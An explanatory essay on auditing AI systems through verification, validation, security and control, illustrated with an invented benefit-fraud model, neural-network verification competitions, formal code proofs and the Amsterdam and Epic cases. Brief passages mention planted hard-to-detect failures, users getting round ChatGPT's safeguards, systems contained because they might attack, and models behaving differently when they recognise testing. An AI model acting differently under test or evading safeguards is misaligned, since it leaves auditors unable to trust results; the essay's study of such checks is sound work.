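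False assumptions are a bigger problem for AI systems than for conventional programs. Russell and colleagues explain that engineers judge a conventional program against a fixed and known machine, whereas AI systems often work in surroundings that their designers know only in part. Engineers can instead verify that the system acts correctly given the information it has. This is easier to establish, but it doesn't prevent harm when the information is wrong. In May 2016, a self-driving Tesla hit a truck's trailer in a fatal crash, which Tegmark attributes to the false assumptions that the trailer's bright white side was part of the sky and that the driver was paying attention and would step in. A car could act correctly on the information that the road was clear and still hit the trailer.

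Engineers can't solve the problem by verifying the specification too. To prove that satisfying ψ leads to desirable behaviour, they would need a separate formal definition of "desirable", and Russell and colleagues point out that there isn't one. They add that a correct specification can be harder to write than correct code. The same limit applies to the approach in *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025), where neural networks write ordinary software along with a formal check of it, instead of being deployed directly. The check can show that the software meets its specification, but people still have to judge whether the specification is right.

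### An invented example: flagging benefit claims

The following example is invented. An office pays housing benefit, which helps people on low incomes with their rent. It handles 40,000 claims a year, of which 400 are fraudulent and 39,600 are honest. A model trained on past claims gives each new claim a score, and it flags claims with high scores so that an officer can check them for fraud. The office has written a specification with these requirements:

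- The model must flag at least 70% of fraudulent claims, which is 280 out of 400.
- The model must flag at most 4% of honest claims, which is 1,584 out of 39,600.
- No flag may stop a payment without an officer's decision.

These requirements are ψ. The office's main assumption, φ, is that new claims arrive on the same form as the past claims the developers tested the model on, and resemble them.

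A model that only just meets both percentages flags 1,864 claims, and 1,584 of them (85%) are honest, because honest claims are much more common than fraudulent ones. An officer who treated every flag as proof of fraud would be wrong about most of the flagged claims. The model would still meet its specification, and verification wouldn't show whether the office should have accepted the two percentages.

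Suppose the office introduces a form that asks for weekly instead of monthly income, and the model treats the smaller numbers as suspicious. It starts flagging 9% of honest claims, which is 3,564 a year. The original test results were accurate, but φ is no longer true. Or suppose the form stays the same and the model meets both percentages, but officers take ten weeks to look at a flagged claim. If the claim is new, the office can say that the flag hasn't stopped a payment, since no payment has started. The claimant may lose their home while waiting, even though the office has complied with ψ as written.

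### How the four fit together

An auditor can't verify anything until someone has written a specification. If the office had promised only that its model "targets fraud responsibly", the auditor would have no percentage to test. Validation means judging whether the specification and its assumptions suit the claims and people the office actually deals with.

Security protects what verification and validation rely on. If a contractor replaces the model file after the audit, the auditor's results describe a model that the office no longer uses. If claimants buy a list of answers that avoid a flag, they deliberately make φ false, because their claims no longer resemble past ones. Control limits the damage when the other checks fail. Officers can reduce the harm from a bug, a poor specification or an attack if they can pay a flagged claim, correct an error or switch off the model.

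None of the four guarantees any of the others. If the office chose sensible percentages but its model catches only 220 of the 400 fraudulent claims, the specification is valid but the system doesn't meet it. The office might protect the model so well that nobody can alter it and still have a model that flags the wrong people. A secure model that meets a good specification in January may have to stop running in June because the law has changed, and the officers may then find that the payment software won't release money without a score.

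Officers may also have full power to override the model but no way of knowing that they should. Tegmark describes a similar problem at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where a reactor partly melted down in 1979. The operators thought a warning light showed whether a critical valve was open or closed, but it showed only whether the system had sent a signal to close the valve, which had stuck open.

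Work on one requirement can still help with another. Heartbleed, a bug in widely used software for secure communication, went unnoticed from 2012 to 2014, and Tegmark infers from such cases that better tools for verification and validation will improve security too. The requirements can also overlap. For very capable future systems, Russell and colleagues include under security the "containers" that would hold a system whose own behaviour might be harmful, so that the possible attacker is the system itself. Such measures could equally be classed as control.

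Verification, validation, security and control work better as questions to ask about every requirement than as categories for sorting requirements, because one requirement may need several kinds of check. For example, the housing office's rule about officers' decisions is a control requirement, but an auditor verifies it by looking in the payment records for payments that stopped without a decision. Asking whether a decision after ten weeks is any use to the claimant is validation, and asking who could edit the payment records is security.

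### The same words with other meanings

Developers of learned systems often use "validation" in a different sense. They usually split their data into a training set, from which the model learns, a validation set, on which they compare versions and choose settings, and a test set, which they keep back until the end. The housing office's developers might use 8,000 old claims as a validation set to decide how high a score should trigger a flag. This would help them find the threshold that comes closest to the 70% and 4% targets, but not tell them whether those targets are right. *Towards algorithm auditing* (Koshiyama, Kazim and colleagues, 2024) uses the word this way when it lists "model validation" under robustness. So when an operator says "we validated the model", an auditor should ask what that involved.

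The glossary of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which Russell and Tegmark helped draft, distinguishes "validation" from "validity". Validation concerns whether people built the right system, while validity is how well a test measures what it claims to measure. An auditor of the housing office needs both ideas. The model might flag 70% of the claims that investigators recorded as fraudulent, but that figure is a poor measure of whether the model meets the 70% requirement if investigators overlooked many frauds or recorded honest mistakes as fraud.

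In auditing generally, verifying a claim means checking it against evidence, whatever the claim is about. An auditor who confirms that only two employees can change the model has verified a claim in this sense, although the claim is about security.

Accountants use "controls", usually in the plural, for procedures that prevent or reveal errors and fraud, such as requiring two signatures on large payments. The housing office's password rules and access logs are controls in this sense, but they belong under security here. Engineers use "control" for managing a system's behaviour despite disturbances, often with a feedback loop, as a thermostat does. A program that switched off the housing model whenever it flagged more than 6% of claims would be control in the engineering sense. Human control would also require that officers could stop the model themselves and would know when to do so.

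### Other ways to divide the work

*The Singapore Consensus* divides its topics into three areas: risk assessment, development and control. Validation and verification both come under development, along with design, and security has no area of its own. Control covers more than it does for Russell and colleagues, because it includes monitoring the wider AI ecosystem and helping society adapt. The topics are grouped partly by when people do the work, and the document notes that the areas overlap. For example, a filter that blocks dangerous questions to a chatbot may count as design or as control, depending on whether one treats the filter as part of the system.

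The separate area for risk assessment makes sense because the document is mainly about general-purpose systems, which can do many tasks that nobody specified. An evaluator of such a system has to find out what it could do, such as whether it could substantially help someone carry out a cyberattack, and how likely and severe the harm would be. Russell and colleagues' four questions don't directly cover likelihood and severity. They suit the housing office better because its system is narrow and has a written specification, but the office's auditor would still have to estimate how much harm each failure could do to decide where to spend the most time.

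Koshiyama and colleagues divide algorithm audits by the qualities a system should have: performance and robustness, freedom from bias, explainability, and privacy. Performance and robustness includes accuracy, protection against attacks, reproducible results, and fallback plans, which they connect with formal verification. This category therefore covers most of what Russell and colleagues separate into verification, security and control.

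With these headings, an auditor will look for bias and privacy problems even if the operator's specification doesn't mention them, which helps when the operator wrote the specification to suit itself. However, no heading covers whether the specification is right. Koshiyama and colleagues suggest that designers state in advance what an algorithm is supposed to do, so that others can judge whether it performed as intended. This would give an auditor something to verify against, but the stated aim could still be bad.

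Koshiyama and colleagues also warn that improving one quality may worsen another. Reducing bias may make a system somewhat less accurate, for instance, and protecting privacy may make it harder to measure how the system affects different groups. Similar conflicts can arise among the four requirements. If the housing office encrypts its records so strictly that officers can't see why a claim is in the queue, it improves security but weakens control.

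### Where do fairness and privacy belong?

Russell and colleagues do not list fairness or privacy among their four areas. They put privacy under research in law and ethics, alongside questions such as liability for self-driving car accidents. A research agenda can reasonably cover the remaining topics in other sections, but an auditor who uses only the four areas as a checklist could miss both fairness and privacy.

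Fairness fits reasonably well under validation. Suppose that 3,600 of the housing office's honest claims come from people with irregular earnings, and the model flags 30% of these (1,080 claims) but only 1% of the other 36,000 (360 claims). In total it flags 1,440 honest claims, or 3.6% of them, which is within the 4% limit. The system meets its specification even though an honest claimant with irregular earnings is 30 times as likely as another honest claimant to face a fraud check. An auditor can object that the specification is wrong because it limits only the overall rate.

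Whether this counts as a failure of validation depends on whose wishes matter. Russell and colleagues speak of "unwanted" behaviour but don't say who must not want it. The office's managers might be content, since the model finds enough fraud and stays within its limit. *The Singapore Consensus* defines validation with reference to the needs of "the user, developer, or society", which would include fairness. If only the operator's wishes count, fairness is left out unless equality law or the audit's own standard requires it. The broader reading is better for an audit, because the people whose claims the model flags had no part in writing the specification.

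Even on the broader reading, the auditor needs the office to decide what it means by fairness. Koshiyama and colleagues note that no algorithm can satisfy every reasonable definition at once. For example, two groups might each file 1,000 claims, of which 50 are fraudulent in one group and 10 in the other. If the model flags 70% of fraudulent claims and 4% of honest ones in both groups, its error rates are equal. But in the group with more fraud it flags 35 fraudulent and 38 honest claims, so nearly half of the flags are correct. In the other it flags 7 fraudulent and about 40 honest claims, so only about 15% are correct. The office could equalise the error rates or the reliability of a flag, but with this model it can't do both. Once the office has written its choice into the specification, an auditor can verify whether the model meets it.

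Privacy is harder to place because it concerns how people built a system as well as how the system behaves. Part of it is security, since Koshiyama and colleagues describe attacks in which an outsider queries a model to work out whether a particular person's data were in its training set, or to build a copy of the model. But they also want developers to train models on no more personal data than necessary, and developers can breach this principle without the model leaking anything. If the housing office trained its model on claimants' medical notes, the model might find 75% of fraudulent claims instead of 70%, and tests of its flags alone would show only an improvement. The auditor would have to check the training records, and would have a clear standard for doing so if the specification allowed the model to use only the answers on the claim form.

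## Does the system meet its specification? (verification)

The hypothetical housing-benefit office has promised that its model will flag at least 70% of fraudulent claims and at most 4% of honest ones, and that no flag will stop a payment without an officer's decision. An auditor has to test the two percentages on real claims, because nobody can define an honest claim by what is entered on a form. Ordinary code enforces the payment rule, so engineers can prove that the rule holds. They can sometimes prove things about a neural network too, though not that it meets either percentage. For example, they might be able to prove that raising the stated rent by £1 never turns an unflagged claim into a flagged one.

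### Proving something about a network

A proof about a network covers every input in a region, including inputs that nobody has tried. In the φ and ψ form, φ defines the region and ψ limits the outputs. Engineers give φ, ψ and the network to a program called a verifier, which proves that the outputs stay within the limits, finds an input whose output breaks them, or runs out of time.

An invented network with two inputs is small enough to verify by hand. Each input, x₁ and x₂, is a number between 0 and 1, and the network computes

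a = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

b = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

score = a + b

The function max(0, z), called ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero. Because it is nonlinear, it lets a network compute more than a weighted sum. Suppose the score must never exceed 1.2.

The crudest method is to work out the range of each quantity separately. Since x₁ + x₂ − 1 lies between −1 and 1, a lies between 0 and 1. The same goes for b, so the score is at most 2. This bound is correct but too high to settle whether the score can exceed 1.2. It adds the largest possible a to the largest possible b, and no input produces both, because a is 1 only when x₂ is 1, and b is 1 only when x₂ is 0.

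A better method keeps the inputs in the formula. When z lies between −1 and 1, max(0, z) is at most (z + 1)/2, the straight line joining its values at z = −1 and z = 1. So a is at most (x₁ + x₂)/2, and b is at most (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. When the verifier adds these bounds, x₂ cancels out, so the score is at most x₁ + 0.5, which is at most 1.5. This bound is closer but still not tight enough.

The verifier can then split the problem into cases, according to which of the two expressions inside the brackets are positive. Within each case there is no bend left, and the score is a simple sum:

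| Positive expressions | Score | Highest possible value |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only x₁ + x₂ − 1 | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | 1 |
| Only x₁ − x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | 1 |
| Both | 2x₁ − 1 | 1 |

The score never exceeds 1, so the requirement holds for every input. If the limit were 0.9, the verifier would report a counterexample, such as x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, which scores 1.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best tools combine straight-line bounds with splitting. Splitting can take a lot of computation. Two bends gave four cases, and each further bend that could go either way can double the number, so verifiers rely on the bounds to rule out most cases without examining them. Some questions will probably always take a long time to answer. One set of problems in the competition consists of 3-SAT logic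 puzzles rewritten as questions about networks. A verifier that could answer every such question quickly would also solve 3-SAT quickly, which would prove that P = NP, something most computer scientists doubt.

### From collision avoidance to photographs

The standard example in this field is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small neural networks that advise aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons (units that compute a sum and apply a nonlinear function to it), five inputs describing the aircraft's situation, and five outputs, one for each possible piece of advice. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues set out ten properties for these networks. One is that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Their checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each of 186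 checks on the same networks.

Collision avoidance suits this method unusually well because there are only five inputs, each has a physical meaning, and experts can say which advice would be wrong in which situation. For photographs, engineers usually settle for showing that small changes to the pixels of one correctly recognised photograph won't change the network's answer. Such a proof doesn't cover any other photograph. The largest network in the competition, VGGNet16, classifies photographs and has 138 million parameters. The organisers set 18 checks on it, ranging from altering a single pixel to altering all 150,528 input values.

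In the competition's main track, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 checks. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to the other 1,182. But a network's number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Konstantin Kaulen tried the same tool on six much smaller image classifiers, all trained to be easier to verify, and allowed 1,000 seconds per check. It ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 checks, including 14% of the checks on one network. Training a network this way can reduce its accuracy. One of the six classified 57% of its test images correctly, and the tool could prove that the answer was correct and stable for only 35%.

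Verifiers are programs and can have bugs. In the main track, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. The winner had one such answer and the fourth-placed tool had 94. Vibecheck, which came second, had none, although its developers built it in two months mostly by instructing Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The organisers hope eventually to require each tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check. An auditor should want such a proof too, because without one the auditor has to rely on the tool being correct.

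In 2026 the competition changed its format for writing specifications so that it can now express a property that compares two runs of the same network. An auditor can therefore write "changing only the applicant's sex never changes the decision" as a property of all possible applicants, whereas matched applications could test it only on a sample. Checking this property with these tools is feasible for a small network that reads a form, if the auditor has its parameters.

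### Why these proofs do not reach large language models

None of the networks that Ladner and colleagues describe is a large language model, partly because those models are so large. One of the competition's problem sets contains two image classifiers that use the transformer, the same architecture as language models. The α,β-CROWN team, which supplied them, reduced them to two and three layers and replaced one standard component to make verification easier. Each has about 70,000 parameters, while large language models have billions.

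The bounds also loosen with depth. In the invented network, the straight-line bound was already 0.5 too high after a single layer of bends. The next layer would start from that inflated range and add its own slack, and after dozens of layers the verifier might be able to show only that the output could be almost anything. Transformers are even harder to bound because they multiply internal quantities together, and straight lines approximate these products less well than they approximate a single bend. Researchers are working on this problem. In 2026, for example, Hai Duong, Thanh Le and ThanhVu Nguyen proposed ZonoGPT, a method for GPT-style models.

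Even a perfect verifier would need a specification. For images, a specification can define the inputs to check as a range of pixel values, because a slightly brighter photograph of a cat is still a photograph of a cat. There is no comparable range for "questions that ask for medical advice", and no formula for "harmful answer".

The competition's safeNLP problems show how far researchers can get. They concern sentences that ask for medical advice or ask a chatbot whether it is human. The researchers generated many rewordings of each sentence, and a language model turned each rewording into a list of numbers. They drew a box around those lists and used verifiers to try to prove that a small network, with about 4,000 parameters, puts everything inside the box in the right category. The proof doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers or any rewording that falls outside the box.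 Such a network could still be useful as a filter in front of a chatbot, but the guarantee would apply only to the filter.

### Proving the code around the model

A learned system also contains ordinary code, which reads the form, passes the answers to the model and acts on the score. Engineers can state a rule for this code mathematically and prove that the code obeys it. A program called a proof assistant, such as Rocq or Lean, then checks each step of the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that AI models are well suited to writing these proofs, because the checker rejects a nonsensical proof and the model has to try again. People need to trust the checker, which is a small program, but not the model that wrote the proof.

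The housing office's third promise is a good candidate for proof. An engineer could write it this way: if the payment program stops the payments on a claim, the records contain an officer's decision to stop them, made at or before that time. The office would arrange its software so that only one function can stop a payment, and that function does nothing unless it finds such a decision. The proof would treat the model's score as an arbitrary number, so the rule would hold for any score, even though nobody understands how the network arrives at it. The proof would also remain valid when the office retrains the model. It would depend on assumptions that the auditor must check separately, for instance that nobody can change the payment database by another route and that only officers can record decisions.

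Until recently, few organisations could have afforded such a proof for more than a small piece of code. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem that applied the technique to 123 open-source libraries. These libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned the tests into mathematical statements, wrote the proofs, and fixed bugs it found. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks. The proofs show that for 239 entry points (the places where a test starts running a library's code), any input under 64 megabytes makes the program exit normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check.

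The guarantee covers only single-threaded programs, which do one thing at a time, compiled for RISC-V processors and given a fixed amount of memory. It also relies on a mathematical model of Linux, not the real operating system. Other bugs are still possible, including wrong answers that don't cause a crash. Where Claude had to fix a library first, the proof applies only to the fixed version, so an operator still running the old one can't rely on it.

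A Russian-language account, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), puts the proofs at about 180 million lines. That is too much for anyone to read, but Rocq can check the proofs without a human reading them. The account also describes two results that go beyond the absence of crashes. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression method, conforms to its published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the programming language Python and proved that it matches a formal description of how Python behaves. The team then ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the rest were known edge cases. This comparison was useful because the proof couldn't show whether the formal description matched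 the real Python.

*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what Leip believes is the first published proof to cover the behaviour of a complete Linux program on x86 processors, which are far more common than RISC-V. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues, 2026) describes using AI agents to prove that parts of a compression library handle memory safely. The agents needed 1,595 sessions for one function. People had the final say over the specifications. The work also exposed a case where the C language doesn't define what the original code should do.

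Someone still has to write the specification first, as Metz notes in *Cyber Defence*. AI models can help with this. According to ScienceToStartup, a site that summarises research papers, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of the problems in a benchmark called CLEVER, but the benchmark's own scoring accepted only 81.3%. The difference suggests it isn't always obvious whether a specification is right, even for short textbook-style problems.

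A written rule helps an auditor even without a formal proof. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the source code of programs with 21 known logic bugs, which break a rule the software should follow. They asked it to reason informally about whether the code was correct. It found 8 of the bugs when it had to infer the rules from the code, and all 21 when the researchers supplied the rules. An operator can therefore make an auditor's work much easier by writing down what its code must never do.

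### Guaranteed safe AI

The payment rule concerns only what happens inside the office's computers. Most people care more about effects outside them. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose extending proof to these effects. Their approach has three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines which effects are acceptable;
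- a verifier, which produces a guarantee that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

The guarantee can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm. The group, which includes Russell and Tegmark, argues that testing alone can't justify high confidence in a dangerous system, because testers may miss a serious failure and a developer could plant one that is cryptographically hard to detect. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT over several months, but users got around its safety measures within a day of release. They add that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade.

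The main objection is that nobody can prove that the world model is correct. Like φ, it consists of assumptions about the system's surroundings, which people can check only by observation.

Suppose the housing office wants a guarantee that no flagged claimant waits more than five working days for a decision. The proof uses a world model in which at most 10 flags arrive each day and officers decide at least 12 a day, in order of arrival. The queue then never grows, and the guarantee is easy to prove. If illness cuts the officers' pace to 6 decisions a day, the queue grows by 4 claims a day. After 20 working days there are 80 claims waiting, and a new one will take about 13 working days. The proof is still valid, but the guarantee fails because the world model no longer matches the office.

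Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate some of this. They want the world model to allow for more than is likely to happen, where possible, and they suggest using several world models at once. If the office's model allowed for days with only 6 decisions, the proof would fail, and the managers would learn before launch that they needed more staff or fewer flags. But this caution only covers problems that somebody thought of. The proposal also requires the world model to include every future effect that bears on the safety specification. That may be feasible for a machine with well-understood physics, but it looks very hard for a chatbot that talks to millions of people.

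The proposal can still help an auditor despite this objection. Engineering theory has made bridges much safer, although nobody has proved that it describes steel and wind perfectly. A world model puts the operator's assumptions in writing, where an auditor can check them one at a time. Testing also relies on assumptions about the world, but people often leave them unstated.

### What a sample of test cases shows

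When no proof is available, an auditor can estimate how often a system fails by testing it on a sample. Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of cases, and an auditor tests n cases drawn independently from the conditions of use. The chance that a single case goes well is 1 − p, so the chance of seeing no failures at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, that chance is 0.999ⁿ, and it is lower still if the true rate is higher. The auditor wants a sample large enough to bring it down to 5%:

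0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

If a system handles 2,995 test cases without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. The 95% confidence means that a system that fails 1 time in 1,000 or more would pass this test at most 5% of the time. The same calculation gives the 299 matched pairs needed to expose a model that treats one pair in a hundred differently. As a quick approximation, n cases without a failure rule out failure rates above about 3/n at the same confidence level.

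A self-driving car would need to cover about three million miles without a safety driver stepping in to show, with 95% confidence, that it fails less than once per million miles. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that one million such miles would make a failure rate below one in a million miles probable, but a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of covering a million miles without failing. They also warn that such a result may stop holding, for instance if human drivers become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them.

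The test cases must be drawn independently. Suppose an operator rewords each of 100 claims 30 times to make 3,000 test cases. If the system treats all versions of a claim alike, the operator has in effect tested 100 cases, and finding no failures rules out only failure rates above about 3%. The cases must also come from the conditions in which people will use the system, and a model that recognises it is being tested may behave differently.

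Auditors also need to know how many tests the operator ran. A system that fails exactly 1 time in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing the 2,995-case test. If the operator runs the test 20 times with fresh cases, the chance of at least one clean run is 64%, and the operator could report only that run. An operator who finds one failure also can't remove it from the results. With one failure allowed, the test needs about 4,740 cases to support the same conclusion.

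Most real requirements allow some failures, as the housing office's do. Suppose the auditor draws 2,000 honest claims at random and the model flags 60 of them, or 3.0%. Another sample might give a slightly different figure, so the auditor works out how high the true rate could be before a count this low became unlikely. At a true rate of 3.7%, a sample of 2,000 would contain 74 false flags on average, with a standard deviation of about 8.4, and 60 or fewer would occur only about one time in 20. The one-sided 95% upper bound is therefore about 3.7%, which is below the 4% limit, so the auditor can report that the model meets the requirement for claims like those in the sample.

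The sample size matters as much as the percentage. If the auditor had found 6 false flags among 200 honest claims, the rate would again be 3.0%, but the upper bound would be nearly 6% and the test would be inconclusive. With 2,000 claims, the model passes with 65 false flags but does not pass with 66, even though the rate is then only 3.3%. An operator who wants to be sure of passing needs a model with a false-flag rate well below the limit.

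The requirement to flag 70% of fraudulent claims is harder to check because only one claim in a hundred is fraudulent, so a random sample needs about 10,000 claims to contain 100 frauds. If the model flags 75 of those 100, the 95% lower confidence bound is about 67%, which is below the required 70%. If it flags 300 of 400 frauds, the lower bound rises to about 71% and the model passes. The office receives 400 fraudulent claims in a year, so an auditor might have to wait that long to confirm that the model meets the requirement, and start again if the office retrains it in the meantime.

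Testing becomes impractical when failures must be extremely rare. Showing that a system fails less than once in a million cases takes about three million cases without a failure. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a standard way around this, combining safeguards. If two safeguards each fail at most once in 1,000 cases, and their failures are independent, both fail together at most once in a million cases. An auditor can check each one with about 3,700 clean cases and have 95% confidence in both at once. However, two models trained on the same data may well fail on the same cases. If the second fails on half the cases that the first one misses, the pair can fail once in 2,000 cases, 500 times the calculated limit. The auditor can check for this by running the second safeguard on cases that the first one missed.

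## Is the specification the right one? (validation)

Suppose the model at the invented housing-benefit office passes verification. It flags 70% of fraudulent claims and 4% of honest ones, as the office promised. The office may still have the wrong system, and more tests against the same two percentages won't reveal that. An auditor has to examine how a flag affects the claimant and how the office determined which past claims were fraudulent.

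### Why 85% of the flags are wrong

The model wrongly flags 4% of honest claimants, but there are 99 honest claims for every fraudulent one, so only 280 of its 1,864 flags a year (15%) are correct.

In general,

share of flags that are correct = s·p / (s·p + f·(1 − p))

where p is the share of all claims that are fraudulent, s is the share of fraudulent claims that the model flags, and f is the share of honest claims that it flags. For the office this is 0.007 / (0.007 + 0.0396), or 15%. If s and f stay the same and fraud becomes more common, the result changes enormously:

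| Fraudulent claims among 40,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 (50%) | 14,000 | 800 | 95% |
| 4,000 (10%) | 2,800 | 1,440 | 66% |
| 400 (1%) | 280 | 1,584 | 15% |

A supplier who tested the model on old claims, half of them fraudulent, could truthfully report that 95% of its flags were correct. So an auditor given such a figure should ask how common fraud was among the test cases. A better detection rate wouldn't help much, because even if the model caught all 400 frauds, only 20% of its flags would be correct. At the present detection rate, the model would have to flag only 0.7% of honest claims, instead of 4%, for half of its flags to be correct.

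The 15% doesn't prove that the specification is wrong, since only 1% of checked claims would be fraudulent if officers chose them at random. Whether it is wrong depends on what the office does with a flag. An honest claimant loses little if an officer makes a ten-minute phone call while the payments continue. But if the check means a home visit and a ten-week wait for money, 1,584 honest claimants a year go through that.

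The auditor should therefore ask what a check involves, whether officers know that most flags are wrong, and how often the old process picked honest people. The auditor should also ask how much staff time it takes to find each fraud. If each check takes three hours, the office spends about 20 hours on every fraud it catches. Finally, the auditor should find out whether the person who accepted the 4% limit had seen the figure of 1,584.

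### The office's records and the fraud they miss

The developers trained the model to predict a label, which is the recorded outcome of each past claim. The label is only a proxy for whether the claim was fraudulent. If investigators recorded some honest mistakes as fraud, the model learns to predict those errors too. An auditor can give a sample of old files to two investigators who work separately and see how often they agree. If they often disagree, the model's agreement with the labels is weak evidence that it identifies fraud.

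The records also lack outcomes for claims that nobody investigated. Suppose that under the old process, investigators examined 2,000 claims a year and found 200 of that year's 400 frauds. The records list the 200 they missed as honest. A new model flags 160 of the known frauds and 60 of the missed ones. Measured against the records, it catches 80% of fraud, which meets the 70% requirement, and the 60 missed frauds count as false flags. In fact it catches 220 of the 400 frauds, or 55%, and fails the requirement.

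The remedy is to investigate a random sample of the claims that the model did not flag, but a useful estimate takes many investigations when fraud is rare. A model that just meets the specification leaves 38,136 claims unflagged, 120 of them fraudulent. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about three frauds. From three, the auditor could conclude with 95% confidence only that the model misses between about 24 and 330 frauds a year, and so catches between 46% and 92% of all frauds. The office would have investigated nearly 1,000 honest people to learn this. A lighter check, such as comparing documents without contacting the claimant, would make larger samples easier to justify.

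### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam ran into most of these problems with Smart Check, a system it built to pick out welfare applications for investigation. According to *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), published by the Pulitzer Center, the city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the applications it investigated. It chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that people can read. The model scored each applicant on 15 characteristics, which did not include gender, nationality or age.

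The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by investigative journalists, notes that more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", although caseworkers flagged only about 7% of recipients. The city admitted that the label was open to subjective interpretation.

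To test the model, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it. But the direction of the bias depends on the measure. By Lighthouse's figures, the original model wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of all Dutch ones, but 39.6% of its flags on Dutch applicants were wrong, compared with 33.3% of its flags on non-Dutch applicants. The city chose the first measure to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly.

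The developers then retrained the model, giving more weight to some past cases and less to others, until the gap between Western and non-Western applicants had almost disappeared. Internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. In *Researchworthiness*, the system's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, the city told the public that the model chose cases better than staff did and treated groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics.

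In 2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 live applications. The Pulitzer Center story reports that it flagged more people than before and was no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others. The city stopped the pilot that November.

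Lighthouse Reports attributes some of the extra flags to a threshold that was too low, as one would expect after training on cases where "investigation worthy" was the most common answer. The city could have raised the threshold. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and part of it may be chance. If the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women and the model had wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a 22% gap would mean wrongly flagging 80 men and 98 women. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about 15% of the time. The pilot's manager wanted another 12 months of testing because the city could not definitely say that the model wasn't discriminating.

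The two accounts also differ on whether the city could compare the model with caseworkers. The Pulitzer Center story says a person reviewed each application at the same time as the model, while Lighthouse says the model had fully replaced the old screening, leaving the city nothing to compare it with. If Lighthouse is right, the city couldn't tell whether the model had got worse or the applicants had changed.

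Smart Check shows why a readable model still needs validation. Anyone with the model could see how it weighed the 15 characteristics, but not how it would treat next year's applicants. Unusually, the city also tested its caseworkers for bias and found that they too wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others. When it dropped Smart Check, it went back to relying on those caseworkers.

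### A hospital alert that changes from site to site

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that can make organs fail, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose patient-record software many American hospitals use, released a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals installed it. Several outside evaluations, including one in 2021, then found that the model performed poorly.

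The usual measure is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, results for Epic's first model ranged from 0.47 to 0.83.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests some reasons. One is that the model used antibiotics as a predictor, so it may have been reflecting what doctors already suspected. Another is that it was judged against non-clinical labels. Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital system can adjust using data from its own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 organisations still used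 the first.

Epic told the researchers that the new version scored 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. The paper's source for these figures is a Microsoft Teams meeting. Wong and colleagues tested the model on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, and set the alert threshold at each so that it caught 60% of the sepsis cases:

| Health system | Model's score (0.5 = guessing) | Alert threshold (0–100) | Share of alerts that were correct |
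|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

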